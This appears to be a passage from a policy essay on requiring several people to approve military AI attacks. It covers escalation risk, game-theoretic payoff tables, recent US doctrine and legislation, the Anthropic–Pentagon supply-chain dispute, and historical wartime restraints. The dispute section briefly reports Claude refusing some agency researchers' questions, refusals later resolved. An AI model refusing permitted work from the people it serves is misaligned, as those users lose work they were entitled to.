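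Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by several percent within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. Prices began to recover after an exchange automatically halted one important market for five seconds, but two enemies at war have no exchange that can halt the fighting. There is little military evidence. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems contributed to unintended escalation, but it was one game with human players. No real case of escalation between two fully automated forces is publicly known.

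The limits in an approval rule would help here. Defences that may shoot only at incoming weapons do not return fire, so they do not escalate the exchange. A swarm with permission for 40 warheads can't fire a forty-first until several people agree. However, if the enemy had meant to attack all along, waiting for their answer would hurt the side using the swarm.

### Numbers, cost and fewer soldiers

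Much of the advantage of full automation comes from needing fewer people and risking fewer lives, rather than from speed. Flying 10,000 drones takes 10,000 pilots if each drone needs its own, but only 250 people if one person can supervise 40. Kahn and colleagues report that before the Iran war, a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000 support staff. An army can also send cheap machines where it would not risk a crew.

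Requiring several people to approve each mission as a whole gives up almost none of this. However, the reduction in soldiers also makes an automated army dangerous at home.

A simple model gives a rough comparison between the value of speed and numbers. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester argued in 1916 that, when every unit can aim at every enemy unit, a force's fighting strength is proportional to each unit's rate of effective fire multiplied by the square of the number of units. If the rate of fire depends on the cycle in the earlier example, a rival whose cycle is 2.5 times as fast has the same advantage as one with 58 percent more drones, since the square root of 2.5 is 1.58. A cycle 1.11 times as fast is worth only about 5 percent more drones.

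A state that kept a six-minute approval for every strike could in principle offset the delay by buying that many more drones. But Lanchester's model fits real battles poorly and leaves out surprise, so the state could need far more drones than the model predicts if the faster side destroys them before they take off.

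## How competition puts pressure on approval rules

A state that could tolerate the delay of multi-party approval might still drop the rule because it expects its rivals to automate. The automation premise of the speed objection depends on this pressure. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, helps show when a state should drop the rule in response.

### Three versions of the choice

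Suppose two rivals each decide whether to keep human approval for attacks or to drop it and automate fully. The tables below give invented payoffs for one rival, and higher numbers are better. The other rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

In the first version, dropping approval always pays.

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| This state keeps approval | 3 | 0 |
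| This state drops approval | 4 | 1 |

If its rival keeps human approval, a state gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it, because dropping it gives the state an advantage over a slower enemy. If the rival drops approval, the state gets 1 by dropping it too and 0 by keeping it. Both states therefore drop approval and get 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the speed objection depends on something like it.

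The second version changes only the payoff for dropping approval while the other side keeps it. That payoff is now 2, perhaps because the machines make mistakes or start fights that nobody wanted, and the extra speed does not make up for the harm.

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| This state keeps approval | 3 | 0 |
| This state drops approval | 2 | 1 |

The state now does best by matching its rival, so it has to guess what the rival will do. Let *p* be the chance that the rival keeps approval:

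expected payoff from keeping = 3*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p*

expected payoff from dropping = 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

The state does better by keeping its approval rule when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* is greater than one half. If it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival will keep approval, it expects 1.8 from keeping the rule and 1.6 from dropping it. At 40 percent, it expects 1.2 from keeping the rule and 1.4 from dropping it, so it drops the rule.

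The third version starts with the first table and adds two points whenever the state keeps the approval rule, because this protects the state from a seizure of power at home.

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| This state keeps approval | 5 | 2 |
| This state drops approval | 4 | 1 |

Keeping approval is now the state's better choice whatever the rival does. The state still suffers militarily if only it keeps approval, but the protection at home is worth more to it than that loss. Valuing the protection at anything above one point would have the same effect. In the second table, keeping approval is the better choice only if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to keep it too, and valuing the protection at even half a point would lower that threshold to 25 percent.

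The real payoffs depend partly on how a state designs its rule. Defensive exemptions and advance approval reduce the delay, so a rival gains less by automating alone, and the first table becomes more like the second. The payoffs also depend on who is choosing. A president who hopes to control the army alone gets no benefit from a rule that would stop him, so he may drop approval even when the country would do better to keep it.

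### When fear of hidden automation comes true

In the second table, a state can drop approval because of a mistaken belief. Satellites can count drones and launchers, but a drone that waits for approval may look like one that does not. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. Their paper is about a race to build AI that surpasses people, but an approval rule is at least as hard to observe, because a state can remove it by changing software and orders.

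Suppose two states, A and B, both require human approval, and each thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other will continue to do so. A then receives a mistaken intelligence report that B has tested a swarm without operators, and lowers its estimate to 45 percent. A now expects a payoff of 1.35 from keeping approval and 1.45 from dropping it, so it drops the rule. B finds out and does the same. When A's analysts later discover that B has automated, they conclude that the report was right, although B was only responding to A.

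A could drop human approval even without such a report. If A thinks B is afraid of A, A may expect B to automate as a precaution and decide to automate first.

A public law naming the approvers might reassure a rival more than a general promise would, though the rival could still suspect secret exceptions. Inspections or an agreement might also raise each side's confidence. Public warnings that the other side is about to automate would lower it.

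### More rivals, and what they know

The second table favours approval less when a state has several rivals. Suppose the state gets the payoffs in the "rival keeps" column only if every rival keeps approval, and that each rival decides independently. With one rival, keeping approval is the better choice if the chance that the rival keeps it is above 50 percent. With three rivals, the chance for each must be above about 79 percent, and with five, above about 87 percent.

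Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a similar problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's safety.

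The choice also depends on enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, then in equilibrium each of the *n* teams chooses:

safety = μ ÷ (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1

When μ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent.

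The race can become more dangerous when each team knows both teams' capabilities, because the stronger one can then set its safety level no higher than its lead. That lead averages one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67 percent, compared with 50 percent when the teams lack this information. Evenly matched teams take almost no precautions, though a team far ahead can be quite careful.

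This result does not mean that states should hide their approval rules. The teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are, and a state that learns its rival is equally strong has a reason to cut its delay. The states in the second table need to know whether their rivals have kept approval, and a state that learns its rival still waits for approval has less reason to cut its own delay.

The model probably exaggerates the pressure on approval rules. It assumes a single race in which the winner takes everything, and few wars are like that. It also assumes that a disaster harms every team equally. A seizure of power does the most harm to the country where it happens, so a state has a stronger reason for keeping its own approval rule than a team in the model has for being careful.

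### The Pentagon's plans

American military planners already cite their rivals' progress as a reason to automate. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to fire at. According to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried in June, a new chapter on the future says that the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also forecasts a move from systems in which a person initiates each action (a human in the loop) to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (a human on the loop).

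The doctrine describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon. It warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for the results whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement describes current practice and does not contradict the doctrine, but a Chinese planner who read both would probably pay more attention to the doctrine.

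On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare under a four-star officer. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to Navy Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He was talking about how the Pentagon buys weapons, which can take years, so the remark is not evidence that approvals before an attack take too long.

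The command does not exist yet. In his memorandum, Hegseth tells the department to prepare a path to it by 1 October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president could create the command under existing law, but he would have to notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate would have to confirm its commander. Meanwhile, the Army plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028.

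Creating a command could make a seizure of power easier by putting the machines and the specialists who run them under one officer, even though it would not remove anyone's approval before an attack. Forethought's second design, by contrast, spreads control among many officers. The danger would be much smaller if the command only trained and equipped forces for other commanders to use.

### What the Senate committee would require

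In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its version of the annual defence bill. The rules would require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). People would have to be able to supervise the systems, stop them and take manual control. The Pentagon would also have to keep records of how the systems chose their targets, and collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

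The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. It assigned a testing office to check that they work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

Most of the text comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial parts come from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, wanted to put the human oversight in Directive 3000.09 into law. This would stop the Pentagon from eliminating human involvement in lethal attacks, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. But the committee's text seems to allow a machine to attack by itself if somebody is supervising and can stop it. It does not require a person to approve each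 attack, let alone several people. Kelly voted against the overall bill, citing its cost and a lack of transparency.

The bill had not become law by early December. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but the Senate has not debated its committee's version because a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff from the two armed services committees have been negotiating a compromise. The talks were in their final stage in early December, and party leaders were considering combining the bill with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

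If no bill becomes law before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, both versions expire. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. As chair, he could put the provisions into the next bill, but that bill would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

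The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

On CNBC on 20 November, Emil Michael said of Anthropic, "They're definitely supply chain risks to the Department of War" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He said that its terms ruled out managing battles and developing weapons, which would make it unusable for much of the defence industry. The restrictions he described go well beyond the two uses that Anthropic says it objected to.

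In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to keep Claude out of military contracts. The Pentagon argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Its evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would breach its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery.

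The courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one, partly because she found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one. The law behind that designation defines a supply chain risk more broadly, and the majority held that the law does not require a hostile motive.

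A Pentagon spokesperson has since told MeriTalk that the department no longer uses Anthropic's products. In his answer to CNBC, Michael ruled out only war and supply chain activities and the uses that Anthropic refuses. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision had appeared by early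 December.

A supplier that can refuse some uses of its product has a little of the power that a distributed veto would give to approvers. This is awkward because voters did not choose the supplier and cannot remove it. Anthropic's terms also did not require several approvers, since having one person make the final decision would have satisfied the company's stated objection.

The appeals court's reasoning could still affect multi-party approval. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude might constrain military operations even if the company could not touch the model after delivery. By that reasoning, the Pentagon could perhaps also exclude a supplier that trained its model to refuse attacks until several people had approved them. The supplier would be in a much stronger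 position if Congress had required the approvals.

### What China and Russia say and build

ABC News' *Pentagon steps on AI accelerator as age of lethal autonomy looms* reported in 2023 that neither China nor Russia had signed the American-led pledge on responsible military AI. China endorses human control in general terms, and its 2022 position paper on military AI calls for safety and control in use, but China had not adopted formal principles like those of the United States, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*.

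At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China has supported a ban on "unacceptable" ones, which it defines narrowly. To count as unacceptable, a weapon must be impossible to stop once activated, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn and expand its functions by itself. A fully automated swarm with an off-switch would not meet this definition, so China could sign such a ban and still build the swarm.

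Less is known about Chinese practice. In 2019 Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, said that Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as capable of lethal strikes with full autonomy. An advertisement is not evidence of how well a drone works, or of whether China's own army would use it that way. The army plans to adopt AI, which it calls "intelligentization", as part of its modernisation by 2035. Some Chinese military writers expect that people will eventually be unable to keep up with machine decisions in battle. But China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no recent combat record to compare with its statements.

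Russia has said at the UN talks that people should remain in control, that each state should decide how, and that existing law is enough. That position leaves room for the V2U drones that choose their own targets in Ukraine. But in Zaporizhzhia, people chose the petrol station that the drone was to attack. The known Russian cases are evidence of automated engagements, but not of machines choosing missions or campaigns.

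### Whether a centralised rival would delegate to machines

The speed objection depends on a rival that never waits for a person to approve force. China and Russia are unlikely to be such rivals in one respect, because both concentrate military authority at the top. In the Chinese army, a commander shares responsibility with a political commissar, and party committees make major decisions collectively. This is a form of joint approval and may be slow, but it is not multi-party approval, because everyone involved answers to the Communist Party and ultimately to Xi Jinping.

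A ruler who distrusts his officers might still trust machines. Wagner, a Russian mercenary force, marched towards Moscow in June 2023 and met little resistance on the ground. A robot brigade ordered to stop it would not have stood aside. Chinese military newspapers have also complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions, which gives Beijing a reason to let software do more of the officers' work.

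But machines also give a ruler new people to distrust, because anyone who can change the targeting software or issue the force's orders could turn the whole force against him. A nervous ruler would probably keep tight control of those powers. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice with Perimeter, its system for guaranteeing nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues cite this "dead hand" as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. But according to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and instead put officers in a bunker, who could launch only if the leadership had given permission in advance.

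A centralised rival would therefore probably let its drones fire without human approval but keep control of the mission. Its commanders might have to wait for approval from the capital whenever they needed a new mission or wider limits. A state with advance approval would work similarly, but several independent people would have to sign. On the assumptions used earlier, approval from any three of five people arrives sooner on average than approval from one named person, so the rival would not always be faster.

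A rival with a single ruler has an advantage in a crisis. That ruler can sign very broad permissions before a war and give them to every commander, without having to persuade anyone who might say no.

### Which approvals the American changes threaten

The 2026 changes mainly threaten approval by a single operator, since several officials could still approve each mission in advance. They cannot repeal a general rule that several independent people must approve an attack, because the United States has no such rule.

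Removing human operators would weaken the protection that armies now provide against coups, because fewer people could refuse an illegal order. The country would then depend more on formal approvals, just as faster machines gave commanders a stronger reason to oppose them.

The Senate provisions would not require many people to approve the use of force, because one commander could satisfy them. They would provide some of the equipment a panel of approvers would need, including a working off-switch to stop a mission and a record of the targets to check it. The text leaves both under military control, so Congress would still have to give the panel access to them.

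## Which wartime restraints gave way and which lasted

Governments have dropped some limits on warfare within hours of a war starting and kept others through years of fighting. Most of those limits covered weapons or targets, whereas multi-party approval governs who decides to use force. Its closest precedent is American control of nuclear weapons, which rivalry with the Soviet Union loosened in one way and tightened in another.

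### Submarines and merchant ships

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 included a rule for submarines, which a protocol of 1936 preserved after most of the treaty expired. A submarine may not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists a search. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if the sea is calm enough and land or another vessel is near. According to the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, which gives the text in *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936), 53 states are parties and the rule is still in force.

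The rule required a submarine to surface beside its target, which was dangerous because a submarine survives by staying hidden. In December 1939 the British submarine Salmon surfaced and ordered the German liner Bremen to stop, but a German aircraft chased the submarine away. According to the Naval Submarine League, Hyman Rickover, then a lieutenant in the US Navy, had argued in 1935 that the rule was impractical and that navies would have to abandon it whatever the treaties required.

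Hitler at first ordered his submarines to obey the restrictions on attacking merchant ships, since unrestricted attacks had helped bring the United States into the First World War. Despite the order, the submarine U-30 sank the British liner Athenia on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, and 112 people died. Britain called the attack deliberate and took countermeasures, which German submariners cited as a reason to drop the restrictions. Germany had largely dropped them against British shipping by October, and Britain followed in the spring of 1940 (Legro 1994, *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*).

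The United States dropped the rule even faster. At 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The order reversed a principle of free navigation that the country had defended since its founding, according to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of Joel Ira Holwitt's book of the same name. StrategyPage's *Book Review* finds that Holwitt refutes the explanation that the order was revenge. The navy had planned the campaign while its lawyers were still debating the rules. Japan depended on imports that came by sea, so sinking its merchant ships promised a large military advantage.

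Breaking the rule had few legal consequences. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarines, had violated the protocol, but did not lengthen his sentence for it, partly because Britain and the United States had fought in much the same way.

### Cities

No treaty protected cities from bombing in 1939. Britain and Germany had only an understanding, reached at the start of the war, not to bomb civilians or undefended cities. It lasted about nine months between them. During that time German bombers attacked Warsaw and Rotterdam, and historians disagree about whether those cities counted as defended.

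By mid-May 1940 German armies were breaking through in France, and Britain had few ways to strike back. One was bombing, which the Royal Air Force (RAF) had spent twenty years preparing for. Its long-serving chief, Hugh Trenchard, had claimed that bombing's effect on morale outweighed the physical damage by 20 to 1.

The RAF bombed Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May, possibly without authority, and the government approved a wider offensive on 15 May. Germany did not retaliate in kind. Hitler allegedly blamed one of the raids on somebody losing his head. On 24 August, twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and hit the city itself, killing four people. Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin the next day, and the remaining restraint collapsed.

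Churchill may well have known that the raid was an accident. In July he had asked about being ready to bomb Berlin by 1 September. Some historians think he wanted to draw German bombers away from British airfields, though Legro finds little direct evidence for this and gives more weight to the RAF's influence. Churchill had doubted for years that bombing civilians could win a war. He changed his mind after becoming prime minister, when the RAF was lobbying him and Britain was better prepared for long-range bombing than for any other attack.

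### Gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the first use of chemical weapons, and Britain and Germany exchanged pledges to respect it when the war began. Both had stocks, trained troops and a reason to strike first, because gas works best against an enemy who is not expecting it.

Several incidents could have started a gas war. In September 1939 Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło and killed some German soldiers. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in the Italian port of Bari, and the gas spread through the harbour and the town. By Legro's account the raid killed some 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, many of them through contaminated water and air, but the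 Allies censored the medical reports and did not retaliate.

The main European armies never went on to use gas against each other, but the restraint did not extend much further. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas, and Germany murdered civilians with gas in its extermination camps.

Fear of retaliation partly explains the restraint on gas. In 1942 Britain ignored strong evidence of Japanese gas attacks in China because it thought India was vulnerable. In 1944, when India was no longer at risk, the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. When Churchill asked them to consider using gas against Germany, they resisted because the RAF did not want to give up bomb loads of explosives and incendiaries. German officers disliked gas because it slowed armoured attacks and clogged supply lines.

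One historian whom Legro cites suggests that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end of the war and that his officers did not carry out the order. If so, they blocked the attacks, as a distributed veto is supposed to allow, although no rule gave them that power.

### Mines and cluster munitions near Russia

The treaty banning anti-personnel mines opened for signature in Ottawa in December 1997. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make or keep such mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

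Five members that border Russia have now left. Lithuania had already withdrawn from the convention on cluster munitions, which are shells and bombs that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area.

| State | What it left | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions convention | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmine ban | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
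| Finland | Landmine ban | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmine ban | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) says that more countries have left the landmine treaty than any other humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments that left cited the threat from Russia. TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty* reports that in March 2025 the Polish and Baltic defence ministers said military threats had "significantly increased", and that the speaker of Lithuania's parliament complained that the enemy "is not bound by any conventions". Lithuania cited the same threat when it left the cluster munitions convention, which the other four had never joined.

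Poland's argument for leaving the Ottawa Convention was similar to the speed objection. Its government said that obeying humanitarian limits while Russia ignored them created a dangerous asymmetry, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a member of parliament, said that Ukraine had slowed the Russian advance in 2022 with almost three million anti-personnel mines. UNN gives no source for that figure, and Ukraine was already bound by the treaty, so it would have broken it by using mines on that scale.

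Much of what followed in 2026 was preparation. In February Prime Minister Donald Tusk said Poland could mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat arose, Reuters reported. *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the campaigners' annual report published in November, found that Poland intended to buy almost 15 million mines and that Finland planned to start making one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Polish production could begin at the end of 2026, according to Common Dreams. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) does not list any of the five among the states that used mines in the period. No other member seems to have left the cluster munitions convention by early December.

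Fear of retaliation was unlikely to restrain these states, because Russia already uses mines extensively. The treaty's exit terms may even have encouraged them to leave before any war began. As Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) explains, a withdrawal takes effect after six months unless the state is at war by then. Ukraine, already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was "suspending" the treaty. Human Rights Watch considers this unlawful, but Ukraine has produced and used mines anyway, some of them dropped by drone.

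The landmine ban still has 162 members, and Lebanon joined during a conflict. Landmines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The increase came mainly from Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the ban, and was not caused by the withdrawals.

### Who held the American bombs

In 1946 Congress gave custody of American nuclear weapons to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The armed forces could train to drop the bombs, but they needed the president's order and the commission's cooperation to get them. In 1948 the armed forces asked for custody and President Truman refused, reportedly because he did not want a lieutenant colonel deciding when to use a bomb.

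The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the Korean War began a year later. The armed forces argued that after a surprise attack there might be no time to collect weapons from civilian storage sites. In April 1951 Truman handed the Air Force the nuclear cores for nine bombs. President Eisenhower transferred far more from 1953, and by the end of the decade the military held most of the stockpile. The commission gave up its last finished weapons in 1967.

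Changes in bomb design made civilian custody harder to maintain. The core of an early bomb was a separate part, so a civilian could keep it locked up while the Air Force looked after the rest. Later designs sealed the core inside the weapon, so whoever held the bomb also held the core. At some bases the commission also let military officers act as its custodians. Custody formally remained civilian, but the officer who was supposed to withhold the weapons now served in the force that would use them.

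Eisenhower went further by authorising some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach the president. No American officer is known to have used that power or to have fired a nuclear weapon without permission. Still, the country had lost an outside body's veto, mainly for the sake of speed.

### Locks and second keys

The same rivalry produced new controls. To deter the larger Soviet army, the United States spread thousands of nuclear weapons across Europe, some of them for use by allied aircraft. In 1960 members of Congress toured the bases and found armed planes on allied runways with little more than an American sentry to stop an unauthorised take-off.

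In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. These locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until somebody enters a code, which higher command sends with the order to fire. Some commanders worried that the code might not arrive in time. But the locks made it easier to justify keeping weapons so near the front, and entering a code took little time.

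Two-person rules, which forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, spread through the nuclear forces in the same period. In the underground Minuteman missile launch centres, two officers must turn their keys together, on switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another centre normally has to do the same. The missiles can still launch within minutes of an order, because the crews are already at their consoles and have rehearsed the procedure many times.

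Peter Feaver's history *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) describes the problem as "always/never", meaning the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise. Locks and second keys address the "never" half, but only for people below the president. Launch officers check whether an order is genuine, but not whether it is wise. The president needs no one's agreement, so these controls fall short of multi-party approval. The locks also moved power up the chain of command.

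Some of the control may also have been nominal. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the missiles' lock codes at eight zeros until 1977 so that the locks would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

### Which explanation fits the cases

The table sets the cases beside three possible explanations.

| Restraint | Outcome | Military gain from dropping it | Fear of retaliation | What the armed forces preferred |
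|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules | Failed within hours or weeks | Large | Weak | German crews and American planners wanted free attacks |
| No bombing of cities | Failed within a year | Britain thought it large | Strong, but did not prevent it | The RAF wanted to bomb |
| No gas | Lasted | Significant but awkward | Strong | Both armies disliked gas |
| Landmine and cluster bans | Several states left | Governments think it large | Weak | Military advice favoured leaving the mine ban |
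| Civilian custody of bombs | Failed over 16 years | Faster use | None | The armed forces wanted custody |
| Locks and two-person rules | Lasted and spread | Small | None | Some resistance, then acceptance |

Military usefulness explains what happened to the rules on submarines and mines. It explains the gas ban less well, because planners on both sides thought gas could be valuable. The danger or delay caused by obeying a rule may have mattered more. A captain who followed the submarine rule risked his crew every time, while generals could obey the gas ban and keep fighting the way they already preferred.

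Fear of retaliation explains the record on gas best, including its use against Ethiopia and China, which could not respond in kind. It doesn't explain the record on bombing cities, because Britain knew that Germany could hit London and sent bombers to Berlin anyway.

Breaches were hard to miss both where restraints lasted and where they gave way, whether the evidence was a sunken liner, a bombed city or soldiers with mustard burns. Governments could not tell whether a breach was deliberate, and they assumed whichever answer suited them. German generals excused the gas at Jasło, and Churchill treated twelve stray bombers as a deliberate attack on London.

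Legro thinks the guesses followed from military culture, meaning an organisation's settled beliefs about the right way to fight. Germany's submarine corps had trained to hunt merchant ships, so its first serious accident was sinking a liner. British submarine crews had trained against warships, and their first accident was torpedoing another British submarine. Legro argues that a military treats an incident as a reason to escalate if the forbidden weapon suits its culture, and plays the incident down if it doesn't.

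He compares this with three other theories across seven wartime episodes. By his own scoring, culture predicts all seven correctly, while the usual view that armed forces push for escalation gets three right. But he chose the episodes and judged the cultures knowing how each episode ended. Culture is also hard to separate from usefulness, since armies tend to prepare for whatever they expect to work.

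The American order of December 1941 fits poorly with Legro's argument. Legro says that the US Navy had neglected the submarine between the wars, despite its potential value against Japan, yet the navy dropped the rule on the first day. The order doesn't refute him, because it was deliberate and his article deals with accidental escalation. But it suggests that a military culture can change quickly when a war makes the forbidden weapon attractive enough.

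### What this means for approval rules

The lessons below are tentative, because six cases are too few to settle anything and these six are not a representative sample. They are famous because something dramatic happened or failed to happen, while restraints that nobody had a reason to break left little record. Three of the cases come from one war and mostly involve the same two countries, both nuclear cases come from one government, and the five landmine withdrawals were close to a single decision.

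If rules fail because they are too burdensome to obey, a requirement for several approvals per engagement would probably be abandoned, as the submarine protocol was. Crews would be in danger every time they followed the requirement. Approving whole missions in advance is more like turning a second key, because it adds little burden once the fighting starts.

Fear of retaliation would support an approval rule less than it supported the gas ban. A state that drops human approval has little to fear except that its rival will do the same, and a rival that has already automated cannot make that threat. But an approval rule also protects against a coup at home whatever the rival does, while a promise not to use gas loses much of its value once the enemy uses it.

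Foreigners might never notice that a state had bypassed its approvers. The approvers are better able to detect this, provided they receive records of every mission and hold keys needed to unlock the weapons.

Training is the part of Legro's argument that a government can act on. German submariners needed written instructions just before the war on how to obey the protocol, because their training had taught them something else. A state that wants its officers to wait for several signatures should make them do so in every exercise and stop promoting those who treat the signatures as a nuisance.

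The landmine withdrawals are relevant to how a legislature writes a rule requiring multi-party approval. A long notice period for repeal would stop a government from dropping the rule in a panic, but a ban on repeal during war could prompt it to drop the rule as soon as war looked likely. Letting the legislature loosen the rule for a few months at a time might be safer, because the full rule would return unless members voted again.

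A restraint that depends on hardware can weaken when the hardware changes. Custody of the bomb's removable core gave the civilian commission a veto, which weakened when engineers sealed the core into the bomb. An approval rule that depends on a separate launch computer could fail too if the next generation of drones no longer needs one. To prevent that, whoever buys those drones would have to include the approvers' keys in the specification.

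## Foreign threats as a reason to concentrate authority

A foreign threat can weaken an approval rule before any fighting starts. People who feel endangered may want one person in charge, and a leader who wants more power has a reason to keep them afraid. The speed objection's comparison premise assumes that defeat abroad and a seizure of power at home are separate dangers that can be weighed against each other, but fear of defeat can make a seizure of power more likely.

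### Lasswell's garrison state

In *The Garrison State* (1941), the political scientist Harold Lasswell described a world in which soldiers, whom he called "specialists on violence", replace businessmen as the most powerful group in society.

The process begins with air war, which puts civilians in as much danger as soldiers. The whole country therefore becomes part of the war effort, and its leaders judge everything by what it adds to fighting strength. Officers learn to run factories, manage staff and shape public opinion. As they take over civilian work, plebiscites replace elections and rival parties disappear. If an assembly survives, it meets briefly each year to ratify what the leadership has decided. The rulers use war scares to persuade people to consume less. A scare that never leads to fighting loses its effect, so Lasswell expected the rulers eventually to want real bloodshed.

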